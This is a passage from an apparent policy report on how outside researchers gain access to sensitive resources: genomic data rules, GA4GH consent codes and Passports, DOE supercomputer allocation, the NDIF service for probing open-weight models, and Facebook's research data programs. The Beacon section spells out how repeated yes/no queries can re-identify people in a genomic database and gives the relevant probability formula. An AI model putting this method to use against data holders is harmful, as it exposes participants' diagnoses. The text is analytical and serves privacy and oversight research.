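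The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has a narrower rule for generative models trained on the human genomic data to which it controls access. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) treats such a model, including its parameters, as a derivative of the data. Approved researchers may develop one if NIH has agreed to that use, but may share it only with collaborators who also have approval, and may not keep it when the project closes. They can apply to renew the project to continue using the model. NIH describes the restrictions as a temporary pause and has asked the public how to protect the data, citing the danger that generative models memorize and leak it.

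UK Biobank has been much more permissive. Under its *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*, researchers may give a trained model to outsiders unless it could retrieve participants' records, generate equivalent ones or otherwise serve as a substitute for the data. The researchers themselves decide whether a model meets this condition. They must return the model's parameters to UK Biobank, which can then offer them to other approved researchers.

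This is hard to reconcile with the oversight committee's view in June 2026 that there was "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' records into reproducing them. The committee called for a faster review of the problem. An output check on the platform will not cover every such model, because some researchers trained theirs on downloaded data and already have them on their own computers.

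## Federated access to genomic data

UK Biobank could put half a million genomes on one platform because it recruited all the volunteers itself. All of Us, a similar program in the United States, had more than 535,000 genomes by June 2026, according to NIH. But a researcher studying a rare disease may find only a handful of patients in each program, with the rest spread across hospitals and archives in a dozen countries.

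Those records often cannot be combined in one place because some countries do not let the data leave, patients have agreed to different uses, and thousands of genomes are expensive to move and store. Removing names does not ensure privacy, because a genome can still identify the person it came from. *Aftermath of bustamante attack on genomic beacon service* describes an experiment in which Gymrek and colleagues inferred surnames by comparing markers on the Y chromosome with the genealogy databases that hobbyists use.

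Under federated access, data stay with their holders, and researchers send their analysis or query to where the data are kept. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH) writes technical standards for this. Knoppers (2014), in *International ethics harmonization and the global alliance for genomics and health*, traces GA4GH to a meeting of funders and researchers in January 2013, and *The GA4GH Variation Representation Specification* puts its membership at more than 600 organizations. Each holder, rather than GA4GH, sets the rules for who may use its data, and the standards give the holders' computers a common way to express those rules.

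### Coding what patients agreed to

A patient's consent form limits what researchers may do with the data. Traditionally, the data access committee that decides on requests for controlled genomic or health data compares the form's wording, which is often vague, with the researcher's proposal. *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets* (Lawson, Cabili et al., 2021) reports that some committees have read a ban on "commercial use" as excluding all companies, while others have read it as excluding commercial purposes, whoever pursues them. A drug company's scientist doing basic research would get access only under the second reading, while a university team developing a product to sell might get it only under the first.

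GA4GH's Data Use Ontology replaces written descriptions of how data may be used with standard codes that software can read. It grew out of 19 "consent codes" that researchers proposed in 2016, as *Getting your DUCs in a row* explains, and had 25 terms by 2021. Some terms are permissions, such as "general research use", "health or medical or biomedical use" and "disease specific research". The others are modifiers, which add conditions, such as requiring the user to collaborate with the people who collected the data.

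The permissions form a hierarchy. General research includes health research, which includes research on a specific disease, identified by a separate code. A diabetes study can use data coded for diabetes, health research or general research. A study of ancient migrations can use only data coded for general research.

The ontology's developers deliberately kept the vocabulary small so that institutions would share it, and left out most possible combinations of conditions. Someone also has to translate each old consent form into codes, and Lawson and colleagues acknowledge that people may do this differently. The codes remove ambiguity from later decisions, but an error in the original coding affects all those decisions.

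### Passports and visas

A committee's approval is of little use until the computer that holds the data knows about it. The GA4GH Passport standard carries that information. Voisin, Linden and colleagues (2021), in *GA4GH Passport standard for digital identity and access permissions*, define a visa as a digitally signed statement about a researcher. There are five types:

- ControlledAccessGrants: a committee has approved this person's access to a dataset.
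- AffiliationAndRole: she holds a certain position at a certain institution.
- ResearcherStatus: she is a genuine researcher or clinician.
- AcceptedTermsAndPolicies: she has agreed to the conditions of use.
- LinkedIdentities: two accounts belong to the same person.

A service called a broker signs the researcher in, often through her university's login, and collects her visas into a Passport. The system that controls access to the data, which GA4GH calls a clearinghouse, checks the signatures and compares the visas with its rules. If a visa is missing or a signature fails, the clearinghouse denies access. Every visa has an expiry date, and its issuer can revoke it earlier.

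A signature proves who issued a visa and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the issuer checked anything. Voisin and colleagues acknowledge that the standard has no method for deciding which issuers to trust, so participating organizations have to settle that among themselves. A portable credential for AI researchers would need similar agreements.

Other GA4GH standards cover the analysis. With the Workflow Execution Service, a researcher can package her analysis once and send it to computers in several countries, each of which runs it on local data and returns only the results. A Passport can accompany each request, but it shows only that she may run the analysis, so each site still needs some way to check the outputs.

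### One request

Suppose a Finnish hospital has sequenced 4,000 patients who agreed to non-commercial diabetes research. Its archive gives the dataset the code for disease-specific research, names diabetes as the disease, and adds a modifier for non-commercial use. A geneticist at a Spanish university wants to know why some people with type 2 diabetes develop kidney disease. With all the standards in place, her request would go roughly like this:

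| Step | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Finds datasets whose codes allow her study | She chooses codes that describe the study |
| Review | Compares her codes with the dataset's and suggests an answer | The committee decides |
| Approval | Signs a visa with an expiry date | The committee sets the terms, and she and her university accept them |
| Sign-in | Confirms her identity and collects visas for her affiliation, status and approval | Her university keeps its staff records up to date |
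| Access | Checks every visa and runs the analysis, or refuses | Nothing, unless something goes wrong |

The software would suggest approval, because type 2 diabetes is a kind of diabetes and she has declared a non-commercial purpose. *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management* (Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues, 2022) describes the committee's job more broadly, as judging whether the use, the requester and the project's ethical approvals are appropriate. The committee has to decide whether a study of kidneys is still diabetes research and, if a drug company pays for her laboratory, whether to accept that her purpose is non-commercial. The codes also don't cover whether the findings could stigmatize a community.

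The automatic checks are most useful after approval. If a researcher leaves her university for a company, the university stops vouching for her and the clearinghouse denies her access, even if the committee's visa has not expired and the committee does not know she has left. But Passports would probably not have stopped the people who exported UK Biobank data through colleagues' accounts, because the colleagues' permissions were valid.

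### How committees perform

There is little evidence on the committees. In 2022, Lawson, Rahimzadeh and colleagues surveyed 35 committee members around the world for *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* (2024). They recruited some of them from a GA4GH working group that three of the paper's four authors lead, so the sample probably leans toward people who care about standards.

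About 42% of respondents said their committee reviews a request within a week, and 27% said it takes four weeks or more. A researcher who needs data from several places is more likely to face a long delay. If she applies to four committees, and each independently has a 27% chance of taking at least four weeks, there is a 72% chance that at least one will.

Review is only part of the wait for genomic data. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* reports on a 2014 survey that included 80 users of dbGaP, NIH's main archive of genomic studies. Only 37.5% had completed their first application and received the data in under three months, and another 37.5% needed three to four months. NIH may be quicker now. *Genetic variants in recurrent euploid pregnancy loss*, published in November 2026, states that the NIH committee usually responds to requests for its data within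 several weeks, but this excludes the time needed to prepare an application.

Some committees do not respond at all. The Dementias Platform UK passes requests to the committees of dozens of separate studies. *The Dementias Platform UK (DPUK) Data Portal* reports that their median response time was 28 days and the mean was 40. After 200 days without an answer, the platform treats the project as closed, which for the researcher amounts to a refusal without reasons.

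In the 2022 survey, 71% of committee members blamed delays on incomplete applications, 34% mentioned verifying a researcher's identity, and 29% mentioned disagreements within the committee about what the data terms meant. Passports could help verify identity and standard codes could help resolve the disagreements, but neither would give members more time, and 71% said that committee work was not part of their job description. NIH handles tens of thousands of requests a year, and Lawson and colleagues quote its officials saying they can't speed up reviews by "throwing more people at the crank".

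Delay can also change which data researchers use. Lawson and colleagues cite interviews in which geneticists said that easier access led them to choose private companies' datasets over public ones. The customers of a genetic testing company may not represent the population the research is supposed to help.

The committees also follow different procedures. In the survey, 41% of members said their committee needs a unanimous decision, another 41% said a majority is enough, and 15% said the chair decides. A proposal that divides its reviewers could therefore be approved at one institution and rejected at another. Committees in the survey were not given identical requests, so the results don't show how often this happens. Universities' ethics requirements varied too. Among the dbGaP users in the 2014 survey, 16% had needed approval from a full ethics board, while 15% said their institution required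 no ethics approval.

### Automated matching

The Broad Institute, a genomics research center in Massachusetts, built software called DUOS that compares a request's codes with a dataset's and suggests a decision. Rahimzadeh and colleagues report a trial in which DUOS agreed with the human committee on all 51 requests. This is a good result, but the test was small. Even if the requests were a random sample, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 6% at the 95% confidence level. The trial also treated the committee's decisions as correct, which is a problem if committees are inconsistent.

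Rahimzadeh and colleagues argue for the software mainly on grounds of fairness. The software treats identical requests identically and leaves a record that others can audit, whereas most committees do not publish their decisions. The researchers want it to advise committees and give them more time for hard cases.

Committee members seem to agree that a person should make the final decision. Those interviewed for *A qualitative interview study to determine barriers and facilitators* unanimously rejected full automation. In the 2022 survey, 29% of respondents were interested in automatic decisions for data open to general research, but only 14% for disease-specific data, the category that includes the Finnish dataset. NHGRI, the genome research institute within NIH, describes DUOS as semi-automated and says that NIH's committees keep oversight. The geneticist should therefore expect to wait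 for a person to review the request.

### Beacon

Before she applies to any archive, the geneticist might want to know which ones hold genomes with a particular mutation. GA4GH's Beacon standard lets her ask whether any genome in a collection has a given variant at a given position. The service, called a beacon, answers yes or no. *Controlling the signal* explains that data holders turned to sharing summary information about groups of people to reduce the privacy risk. It is hard to see what a single yes or no could reveal about anybody.

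In 2015 Shringarpure and Bustamante showed that a series of answers can reveal whether a particular person is in the collection. The attacker needs to have that person's genome already, or a good part of it, and asks about variants that the person carries. If the person is in the beacon, every answer should be yes, apart from sequencing errors. If not, a yes can come only from somebody else who happens to carry the variant:

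P(yes | person not in beacon) = 1 − (1 − f)^(2N)

N is the number of people in the beacon, each with two copies of the relevant stretch of DNA, and f is the share of copies in the population that have the variant. For a variant found in one copy in 10,000 and a beacon of 1,000 people, the chance that the beacon answers yes even if the person is not in it is about 18%, so one yes is weak evidence that the person is in the beacon. But if the attacker asks about five such variants, and people inherit them independently, the chance of five yeses without the person is about 1 in 5,000.

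Shringarpure and Bustamante's test used only the number of yes answers and did not require knowing how common each variant was, so it took more queries. In their simulations, 5,000 queries were enough for a beacon of 1,000 people. For a beacon they built from 65 Europeans' genomes, 250 were enough. They also used 1,000 queries to detect a real person's genome in an existing beacon. *The Portuguese Beacon* describes how Raisaro and colleagues later improved the attack by starting with the rarest variants, whose frequencies anyone can look up in public databases.

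As with the membership attacks on trained models, a match can reveal a diagnosis.

Shringarpure and Bustamante suggested that operators stop taking anonymous queries and set a minimum size for a beacon. A larger beacon helps because, with 100,000 people in it, the answer for the same variant would almost always be yes, with or without the target, so the attacker would have to find rarer variants. Requiring users to sign in makes abuse easier to trace, and Voisin and colleagues describe a network of European beacons that accepts Passports for this purpose.

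Researchers have also proposed differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to the answers that one person's presence or absence hardly affects them. The noise protects people with rare variants by making answers about those variants less reliable, but beacon users are often looking for rare variants.

For a similar reason, the Census Bureau limits how many estimates researchers can release from one sample. *The Portuguese Beacon*, from March 2026, still names Beacon's lack of query limits as the weakness that makes re-identification possible. Attacks have also become more ambitious. *Beacon Reconstruction Attack*, from 2025, aims to reconstruct participants' genomes with the help of summary statistics, so an attacker would no longer need to start with a participant's genome.

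### How widely institutions use the standards

GA4GH's developers (Lawson and colleagues) reported in 2021 that data holders had applied the Data Use Ontology's codes to more than 200,000 datasets. Nearly all of these, 203,900, came from one Japanese biobank network that counts every sample as a dataset. The other institutions in the count had coded about 2,500 in total. Researchers also may not use the codes once a dataset has them. Between April and October 2020, only 2.6% of applicants for one set of British cancer data had found it with the search tool based on the ontology.

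Early adoption of passports was respectable. By 2021, according to Voisin and colleagues, 32 services in ELIXIR, a network of European life-science data centers, accepted them, some of them test systems. NIH was introducing passports for its own archives, and the charity Autism Speaks had used them since 2019 to control access to thousands of genomes. The European Genome-phenome Archive (EGA) could deliver visas on behalf of 1,349 committees.

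In 2021, GA4GH had not yet connected the ontology to Passports, so approval for one diabetes dataset did not give access to another with the same code. *FAIR data retrieval for sensitive clinical research data in Galaxy* reported in 2024 that the tool for fetching EGA data in Galaxy, a platform for biomedical analysis, did not support Passports. *Common conditions of use elements*, from the same year, found that data holders still had no universal way of stating their conditions of use.

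Even the federated version of the EGA is less federated than its name suggests. *Sharing sensitive data in life sciences* describes an archive in which more than 1,000 committees each decide on access to their own data, and procedures differ between countries. Approved researchers may then download the files to their own computers. Many institutions have adopted parts of the system, but the full process, from coded consent to remote analysis, is still largely a design and not yet routine.

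### NIH's security and country rules

Federated access assumes that an approved researcher can work across borders. Since 2025 the US government has restricted this for data that NIH controls. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced on April 2 that institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela would lose access to its controlled-access repositories on April 4. Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases* quotes an NIH spokesperson as saying that the ban also ended projects already under way. The ban covered a cancer database that scientists in China used heavily.

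The ban depends on where an institution is, regardless of a committee's view of the researcher or project. Software can enforce such a rule easily because an affiliation visa already names the institution. A Justice Department rule that took effect on April 8, 2025, goes further by restricting transfers of bulk health and genomic data both to those countries and to certain people and organizations linked to them.

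NIH has also tightened security. New standards for researchers who use its controlled genomic data took effect on January 25, 2025. In September NIH ordered the repositories it supports to adopt common procedures for access, submission and security, in stages that ended on February 25, 2026. The order covers repositories where federal employees decide who gets access. A repository that can't meet the requirements may move its data to one that can, which could leave NIH with fewer, larger collections.

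In December 2025 NIH proposed a broader policy, still in draft, that would require controlled access for many more types of human data from the research it funds, including protein measurements and scans of the face or head. Researchers could share these data openly only if participants had explicitly agreed and the researchers' institution judged the risk very low, or if a federal law or international agreement provided for it. Other repositories that hold such data would have to review requests in advance, verify identities, apply the country restrictions and meet a recognized computer security standard.

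Under NIH's draft controlled-access data policy, a repository that only requires users to register would not count as controlled-access. For the data the policy covers, this would rule out the simplest use of GA4GH's middle tier, in which researchers prove their status, accept the terms and start work without a committee's approval. *FASEB Responds to Proposed NIH Controlled-Access Data Policy* (Randolph, 2026) reports that FASEB, a federation of American scientific societies, asked NIH to clarify what universities would have to do. Comments closed on March 18, 2026, and Harvard Medical School's *Immediate: Regulatory and Policy Changes* still listed the proposal as under consideration in late November.

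The rules already in force rely on universities to control data their researchers hold. More than a dozen universities have taken steps to comply, according to the Daily Bruin's *UCLA to limit data sharing with 'countries of concern'* (2026). UCLA announced its review process on October 23, 2026, about 18 months after the Justice Department's rule took effect.

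## Supercomputing user facilities

A supercomputer cannot run everyone's calculations at once, so its owner has to choose among good requests, whereas a genomic archive can give the same dataset to a hundred research groups. Two of the US Department of Energy's (DOE) fastest machines are Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. DOE runs both as user facilities, which means it allocates time on them to outside researchers based on the merit of their proposals.

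Computing time is measured in node-hours. One node-hour is the use of one node of the machine for one hour. Frontier has 9,856 nodes, each with a processor and four graphics chips. INCITE (2025) announced a 2026 award of 1,228,800 node-hours on Frontier to Rommie Amaro of the University of California, San Diego, to study a protein on the surface of HIV. That is equivalent to using the entire machine for about five days.

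### Three programs

The Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment (INCITE) program allocates up to 60% of the available time. It is for research too large for other machines, and applicants do not need DOE funding or an American collaborator.

The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), named after DOE's Advanced Scientific Computing Research program, gets 10% to 30% of the computing time. DOE program managers choose the projects, considering DOE's mission and national priorities as well as the quality of the research (DOE Office of Science, *Call for Proposals*). ALCC expected to have 20 million node-hours on Frontier and 16 million on Aurora for the year from July 2026. In the previous round, DOE awarded over 38 million node-hours, including time on smaller machines, to 56 projects (Department of Energy, 2025).

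The directors of the two facilities give out up to 10% of the computing time themselves. They accept requests all year, and most of their awards are small by comparison, up to thousands of node-hours. Newcomers use this time to adapt and test their code.

Unlike the Census Bureau, DOE leaves the largest share of time for questions in which it may have no particular stake.

### From the call to the award

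INCITE calls for proposals once a year. The call for 2027 opened on April 8, 2026 and closed on June 15, with decisions due in November and access starting on February 1, 2027. A team that applied on the last day would wait seven and a half months to start. This wait is acceptable for a three-year study of turbulence, but would be too long for testing an AI model before its release.

INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* gives applicants 15 pages to explain why the work matters and why they can't do it elsewhere. It requires a milestone table and measurements of how the team's code performs as it runs on more nodes. Code that runs well on ten nodes may waste most of the capacity of a thousand. Applicants without these measurements can ask a facility director for computing time to make them, preferably at least two months before the deadline.

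According to INCITE (2024), each proposal goes to a panel of outside scientists, with one primary and two secondary reviewers. They judge the science, the method, the team and the size of the request. Computing experts, including at least one from each facility, assess whether the team is ready to use the machine, but good code can't make up for weak science. A committee of facility managers then works from the panels' rankings and may cut the hours to fit in more projects. DOE has to approve every project.

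Rejected INCITE applicants receive at least three reviewers' reports and two technical reports, whereas the dementia researchers dealt with committees that never replied. INCITE applicants can appeal if there was a procedural or clerical error, but they cannot reargue the merits. INCITE keeps no computing time in reserve, so applicants who win an appeal must still wait for time to become available.

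*2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar* (Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, 2026) gives the figures for the 2026 awards. The table compares them with the previous year's ratios, from a presentation by the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which runs Frontier. Polaris is a smaller machine at Argonne that INCITE no longer offers for 2027.

| Machine | Node-hours requested for 2026 | Node-hours awarded | Ratio for 2026 | Ratio for 2025 |
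|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 82 million | 37 million | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Aurora | 53 million | 29.3 million | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Polaris | 6.9 million | 2.45 million | 2.8 | 6.2 |

INCITE received 142 proposals and supported 75, including 19 of 20 renewals and 56 of 122 new proposals (46%). The program reserves 10% of its computing time for researchers who are less than ten years past their doctorate and have never led an INCITE project. In 2026, they received 16%.

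Reviewers considered 88% of the proposals, about 125, meritorious, so some 50 teams with worthwhile projects got no computing time. Being refused time is therefore weak evidence that anything was wrong with the project or the people. A data access committee, by contrast, should refuse a request only if the use is inappropriate or the researchers can't be trusted with the data, since approving one more user doesn't reduce anyone else's access.

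### After the award

Every institution on a winning proposal must sign the facility's user agreement before its researchers can log in. INCITE warns that delays by a university's lawyers may put the award at risk. Each project also gets help using the machine from a consultant, who usually has a doctorate and works with four or five teams. None of the data holders in the earlier sections promises outside researchers that much individual help.

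Project leaders report every quarter on milestones and publications. If a team leaves much of its time unused, the facility can reassign the hours after talking to the project leader. ALCC takes back a percentage of unused hours on fixed dates in November and March. Teams with multiyear awards must apply for renewal each year, and INCITE has turned some down for lack of progress or for departing from the original plan.

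### Publish or pay

Researchers who intend to publish pay nothing to use the machine. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *User Agreements* sets out the conditions for this "non-proprietary" use: the research must advance the user's field instead of leading to a commercial product, the user must intend to publish in the open literature, and none of the output can need protection as a trade secret. A company can bring confidential software or data and still qualify, as long as all the output is open.

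A user who wants to keep the results private pays the full cost in advance. Berrill and colleagues tell applicants that an average INCITE award is worth several million dollars, which gives an idea of the price. INCITE still puts proprietary proposals through the same peer review as other proposals and requires the same progress reports.

Paying users don't get complete secrecy either, at least at the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), a DOE facility in California. Under NERSC's 2016 *Proprietary User Agreement*, the title and scope of the work are public, and the user has to agree with the center on a "meaningful list" of results to release. US companies that win time through ALCC are an exception to the payment rule, since some or all of their cost is covered under NERSC's *ALCC Proprietary User Agreement*, also from 2016.

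Free access depends partly on whether researchers intend to publish, and a team with a disappointing result could still choose not to publish it. But the default favors publication. In OLCF's *Principal Investigator's Agreement* (2024), project leaders promise to supply copies of their publications and to credit the facility. They do not need permission to publish. The facility also has less need to check outputs than the Census Bureau does, because a simulation of a virus normally contains no one's confidential records.

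### Foreign users and export controls

INCITE accepts applicants from any country in principle, regardless of citizenship, but most of the computing time goes to Americans. Foreign institutions led four of the 81 projects for 2025, or about 5%. Usually 10% to 15% of the peer reviewers work outside the United States, so INCITE tells applicants not to include export-controlled information in their proposals.

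The facility separately screens the people who will use the machine. OLCF denies accounts to applicants from Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria under US export rules for computers. The OLCF policy guide also lists Sudan, and prohibits users from working on behalf of nationals of the listed countries. Project leaders must declare their citizenship and country of birth, and every project member must reapply for access each year.

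Unlike NIH's list, OLCF's does not include China or Russia, though DOE's power to reject any project means that a researcher from an unlisted country has no guarantee of admission. A country list written for one kind of resource may be a poor guide to another. (AI models themselves became the subject of a US export directive in 2026.)

OLCF staff also check each project's description for technology that US law restricts from export, such as some engineering software. If they find any, the project leader has to work with the laboratory's export control group on conditions specific to that project. The leader must report later changes of scope so that staff can review the project again.

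### Sensitive work on a shared machine

INCITE excludes some material, including classified information, work on weapons of mass destruction and personally identifiable information. Under these rules, a researcher could not bring identifiable patient records to Frontier. INCITE allows trade secrets and export-controlled data with precautions.

Those precautions do not include a separate computer. OLCF's *Sensitive Data Rules* warns users that ordinary and sensitive projects may run at the same time, and that foreign nationals may be on the system while a sensitive program is running. The system restricts each user to certain parts of the machine. A team can reserve the whole system, but OLCF then deducts node-hours for all of it from the team's award. If a job needs 1,000 of Frontier's nodes and the team reserves all 9,856, OLCF deducts almost ten times as many node-hours as the job needs.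 A median Frontier award of 700,000 node-hours would cover about three days of dedicated access.

Other controls are fairly ordinary. Users log in with one-time passwords. OLCF disables an account immediately if it finds more than one person using it, a rule aimed at the kind of account borrowing that exposed UK Biobank's data. When a sensitive project ends, its data must be removed from all OLCF systems within 30 days.

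Users have to trust the facility a great deal. OLCF can monitor everything they do without telling them, and staff with administrator rights can open any file or log in as any user. Subcontractors' employees who help with a project may also see its sensitive information, unless the project leader objects. The facility does not guarantee that nobody else will access the data. An outside evaluator who ran secret test questions on an AI developer's servers would have to trust the developer's staff in the same way, even though they might want to know the questions.

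### Public computing for AI research

Governments have begun to provide shared computing for AI. The US National AI Research Resource started as a pilot in January 2024. The National Science Foundation (NSF) led the pilot, and other agencies and companies contributed computing time, data and access to models. In 2025 NSF invited proposals for an operations center to turn the pilot into a lasting program. NSF has also announced state and regional hubs meant to expand access to computing through partnerships with state and local governments.

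Britain's AI Research Resource includes two supercomputers, Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol. Isambard-AI opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. The government promised in January 2025 to expand the resource's capacity twentyfold by 2030.

These programs help academics who have a model to study but not enough chips to run it. They do much less for someone who wants to study a closed model, because that researcher has no weights to load onto the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic both contributed to the American pilot, but they offered API credits, which give only black-box access to their models.

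### The National Deep Inference Fabric

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which NSF funds and Northeastern University leads, comes closest to a user facility for studying model internals. It runs large open-weight models on shared hardware, so researchers can read and alter the models' internal computations without having to run the models on their own hardware.

Suppose the classifier in Casper and colleagues' example succeeds in telling conservative users from liberal ones. The auditor still doesn't know whether the model uses this information. With NDIF she could find out roughly as follows:

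1. She writes a short program using NNsight, NDIF's software library. It specifies a prompt, a layer of the model, and a change to the activations there that makes the user look liberal instead of conservative.
2. The library sends these instructions to NDIF's servers, where the model is already loaded.
3. The server runs the prompt, makes the change partway through the computation and lets the model finish.
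4. She gets back the values she asked to save, such as the logits, and compares them with those from an unaltered run.

If the answer shifts toward liberal views, she has evidence that the model adapts to its user's politics. She could not get that evidence from the classifier alone. Several researchers can share one loaded copy of the model because each researcher's changes affect only her own request.

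NDIF has hosted Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights take up about 810 gigabytes, so it takes at least 11 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to store them. Few university groups have that much hardware to spare. NDIF has let university groups run experiments at this scale that they could otherwise have run only on much smaller models.

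NDIF can't offer this kind of access to a closed model because the developer won't hand over the weights. The developer could in principle offer de facto white-box access by running similar software on its own servers, as OpenSAFELY does when it runs researchers' code on patient records.

But NDIF does not have to keep its models secret. If a user finds a way to download part of Llama's weights through the service, they get only what Meta already offers to the public. Downloading a closed model's weights this way would be theft, so the developer would have to restrict what researchers can save.

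A facility hosting a model could not stop researchers from copying the weights simply by limiting the amount of outgoing data. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 126 layers, and the main activations at each layer consist of 16,384 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, saving them all takes about 4 megabytes per token. Saving them for 200,000 tokens, the length of a long novel, would produce roughly as much data as the weights contain. Many studies need only a few layers, but a limit strict enough to stop someone from copying the weights could also stop legitimate research.

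### Scarcity and secrecy

DOE's review process is designed to ration computing time. Frontier's specifications are public, and a visitor who learns how the machine works does DOE no harm. The main drawback of admitting one team is that another has to wait, so ranking proposals by scientific merit is sensible. The same ranking would help an AI developer allocate limited engineering support or computing time, but the best proposal could still come from someone who would leak the model's weights.

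DOE also wants outside researchers to use its machines, because the public paid for them and gets published research in return. A finding about HIV, whatever it is, does not embarrass the operators of the Frontier supercomputer. An AI developer, however, may lose customers if an evaluator finds that its model deceives users. A promise to publish earns researchers free computing time at Oak Ridge, but it might make an AI company less willing to give them access.

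Berrill and colleagues ask INCITE's users to tell the agencies that fund them how much the program matters to their work. A facility would struggle to justify its budget without outside users, but an AI company can still sell its models without outside auditors unless regulators or customers insist on an audit.

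## Research programs run by social-media platforms

Social-media platforms have much the same reasons as AI developers to keep outside researchers away. Facebook nevertheless agreed in 2018 to share data with academics. It did so during a scandal over an academic who, working as an app developer, had broken his agreement with Facebook by selling users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

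### Social Science One

Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford designed the program. *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* (King and Persily, 2019) explains that a company may show its consultants everything but then usually wants to approve what they publish, and that it shows very little to independent academics, who can publish what they like.

The plan for sharing Facebook's data relied on two groups of academics. Senior scholars on a commission called Social Science One would sign confidentiality agreements, learn whatever they needed to know about Facebook's systems, and give up the right to publish from that information. Other academics would apply for specific datasets, go through peer review, and publish without needing Facebook's approval. Eight charitable foundations paid for the research. Facebook had no say in which researchers got data, but it helped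 choose the commission's chairs and agreed on the general topic. It could also stop a project that threatened users' privacy, its trade secrets or its position in a lawsuit.

The commission had a duty to tell the public if Facebook broke its agreement with the commission, and had no other way to enforce that agreement.

The first dataset was to show how people on Facebook viewed and shared links to other websites. King and Persily expected preparing it to take about two months, but it took twenty. *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* (Nelson, 2019) quotes the foundations' complaint in August 2019 that 83 scholars had won grants but had only part of the promised data, which made some of the approved projects impossible. The foundations recommended winding the program down if the rest did not arrive by September 30.

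Facebook missed that deadline. It had a smaller dataset to offer, which Social Science One described as 32 million links with 17 values each, mostly about how often people had shared the link. In December, *Public statement*, from Social Science One's European Advisory Committee, called the situation "untenable". The committee also asked for outside auditors to verify platforms' data, since researchers otherwise had to trust that the company had supplied complete and accurate numbers.

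Facebook released the full dataset in February 2020. King and Persily report in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that it contained more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million links. That is roughly 260,000 per link, because Facebook had broken down the views, clicks and shares by age, gender, country and month. Nayak (2020) reports in *New privacy-protected Facebook data for independent research* that 60 researchers at 30 universities received the dataset, and that Facebook had by then spent more than $11 million and assigned over 20 full-time staff. This effort suggests that Facebook wanted to do more than look cooperative.

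### Privacy law as a reason

Facebook insisted on differential privacy, which adds random noise to the data, as geneticists have proposed for beacons. King and Persily thought this unnecessary because combining users' data into totals, vetting the researchers and auditing their analyses would have protected users well enough. They point out that noise is what statisticians call measurement error, and that leaving out certain values creates selection bias. Researchers who ignored either could reach wrong conclusions, so King and his colleagues had to develop new statistical methods and software before the data were of much use. Even with those, researchers could not answer some questions about small groups.

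Facebook's lawyers sometimes argued that the company could not allow research on individuals' data, even with names removed, because of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer regulator. King and Persily disagreed, but acknowledged that Facebook, not they, had paid a $5 billion fine after Cambridge Analytica.

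The FTC weakened Facebook's argument in 2021. Input's *Facebook fed researchers super incomplete data* quotes a letter in which the FTC told the company that its order "does not bar Facebook from creating exceptions for good-faith research". But the letter came after the long delay, and it could not settle what European law allowed. By then Facebook was also asking for clearer rules. Its *Submitting Comments on Data Sharing for Social Science Research* (2020) responded to a European plan for a code of conduct on sharing data for research under the GDPR.

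The Cambridge Analytica scandal is a good reason to vet researchers, but not to refuse them access. The academic in that case got the data as a developer, and aggregate data, such as the number of people in each age group who clicked on a link, contains no personal profiles to sell. Still, Facebook's caution made sense from its own point of view, because sharing too much risked another enormous fine, while sharing too little brought only some bad publicity.

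### The missing half

In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the American part of the dataset, which researchers had been using for about two years, was incomplete. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reports that it covered only about half of US users, those who had engaged with enough political pages to reveal their leanings.

Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the problem. According to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*, he found that the researchers' dataset did not match figures Facebook had published that August on top posts. Giglietto had been a member of the European committee that asked for independent checks in 2019. Facebook blamed a technical error. Some researchers said they had lost months of work, and one warned that doctorates were at risk.

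*Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* (Allen, Mobius and colleagues) estimated the share of clicks on links that went to fake news in December 2018. A 2022 addendum repeated the analysis with the corrected dataset, and the estimate fell from 10% to 7%. The error had therefore made Facebook look worse than it was, which makes deliberate manipulation less likely, although studies of other questions may have been affected differently.

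The true figure was lower still. In a separate, representative panel of internet users, only 2.5% of clicks from Facebook went to fake news. The 7% figure was higher because the dataset left out links with fewer than about 100 public shares, a rule Facebook had announced, and people share fake news publicly more often than other links they view. For this result, the documented rule distorted the data more than the hidden mistake did. Researchers can correct for a rule they know about, as Allen and colleagues did, but nobody could correct for the missing users until Giglietto noticed the mismatch.

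### The 2020 election study

In August 2020, Facebook announced a second, more ambitious project, which would measure how its platforms Facebook and Instagram affected people's politics during that year's US election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team and chose 15 other academics to join it.

Facebook (2020) promised that the academics would not answer to anyone at the company or take money from it. The team would register its hypotheses before starting, so that it could not quietly drop an unwelcome result. Facebook could read papers before publication to remove confidential or personal information, but could not block them. The company expected the first papers in mid-2021 at the earliest.

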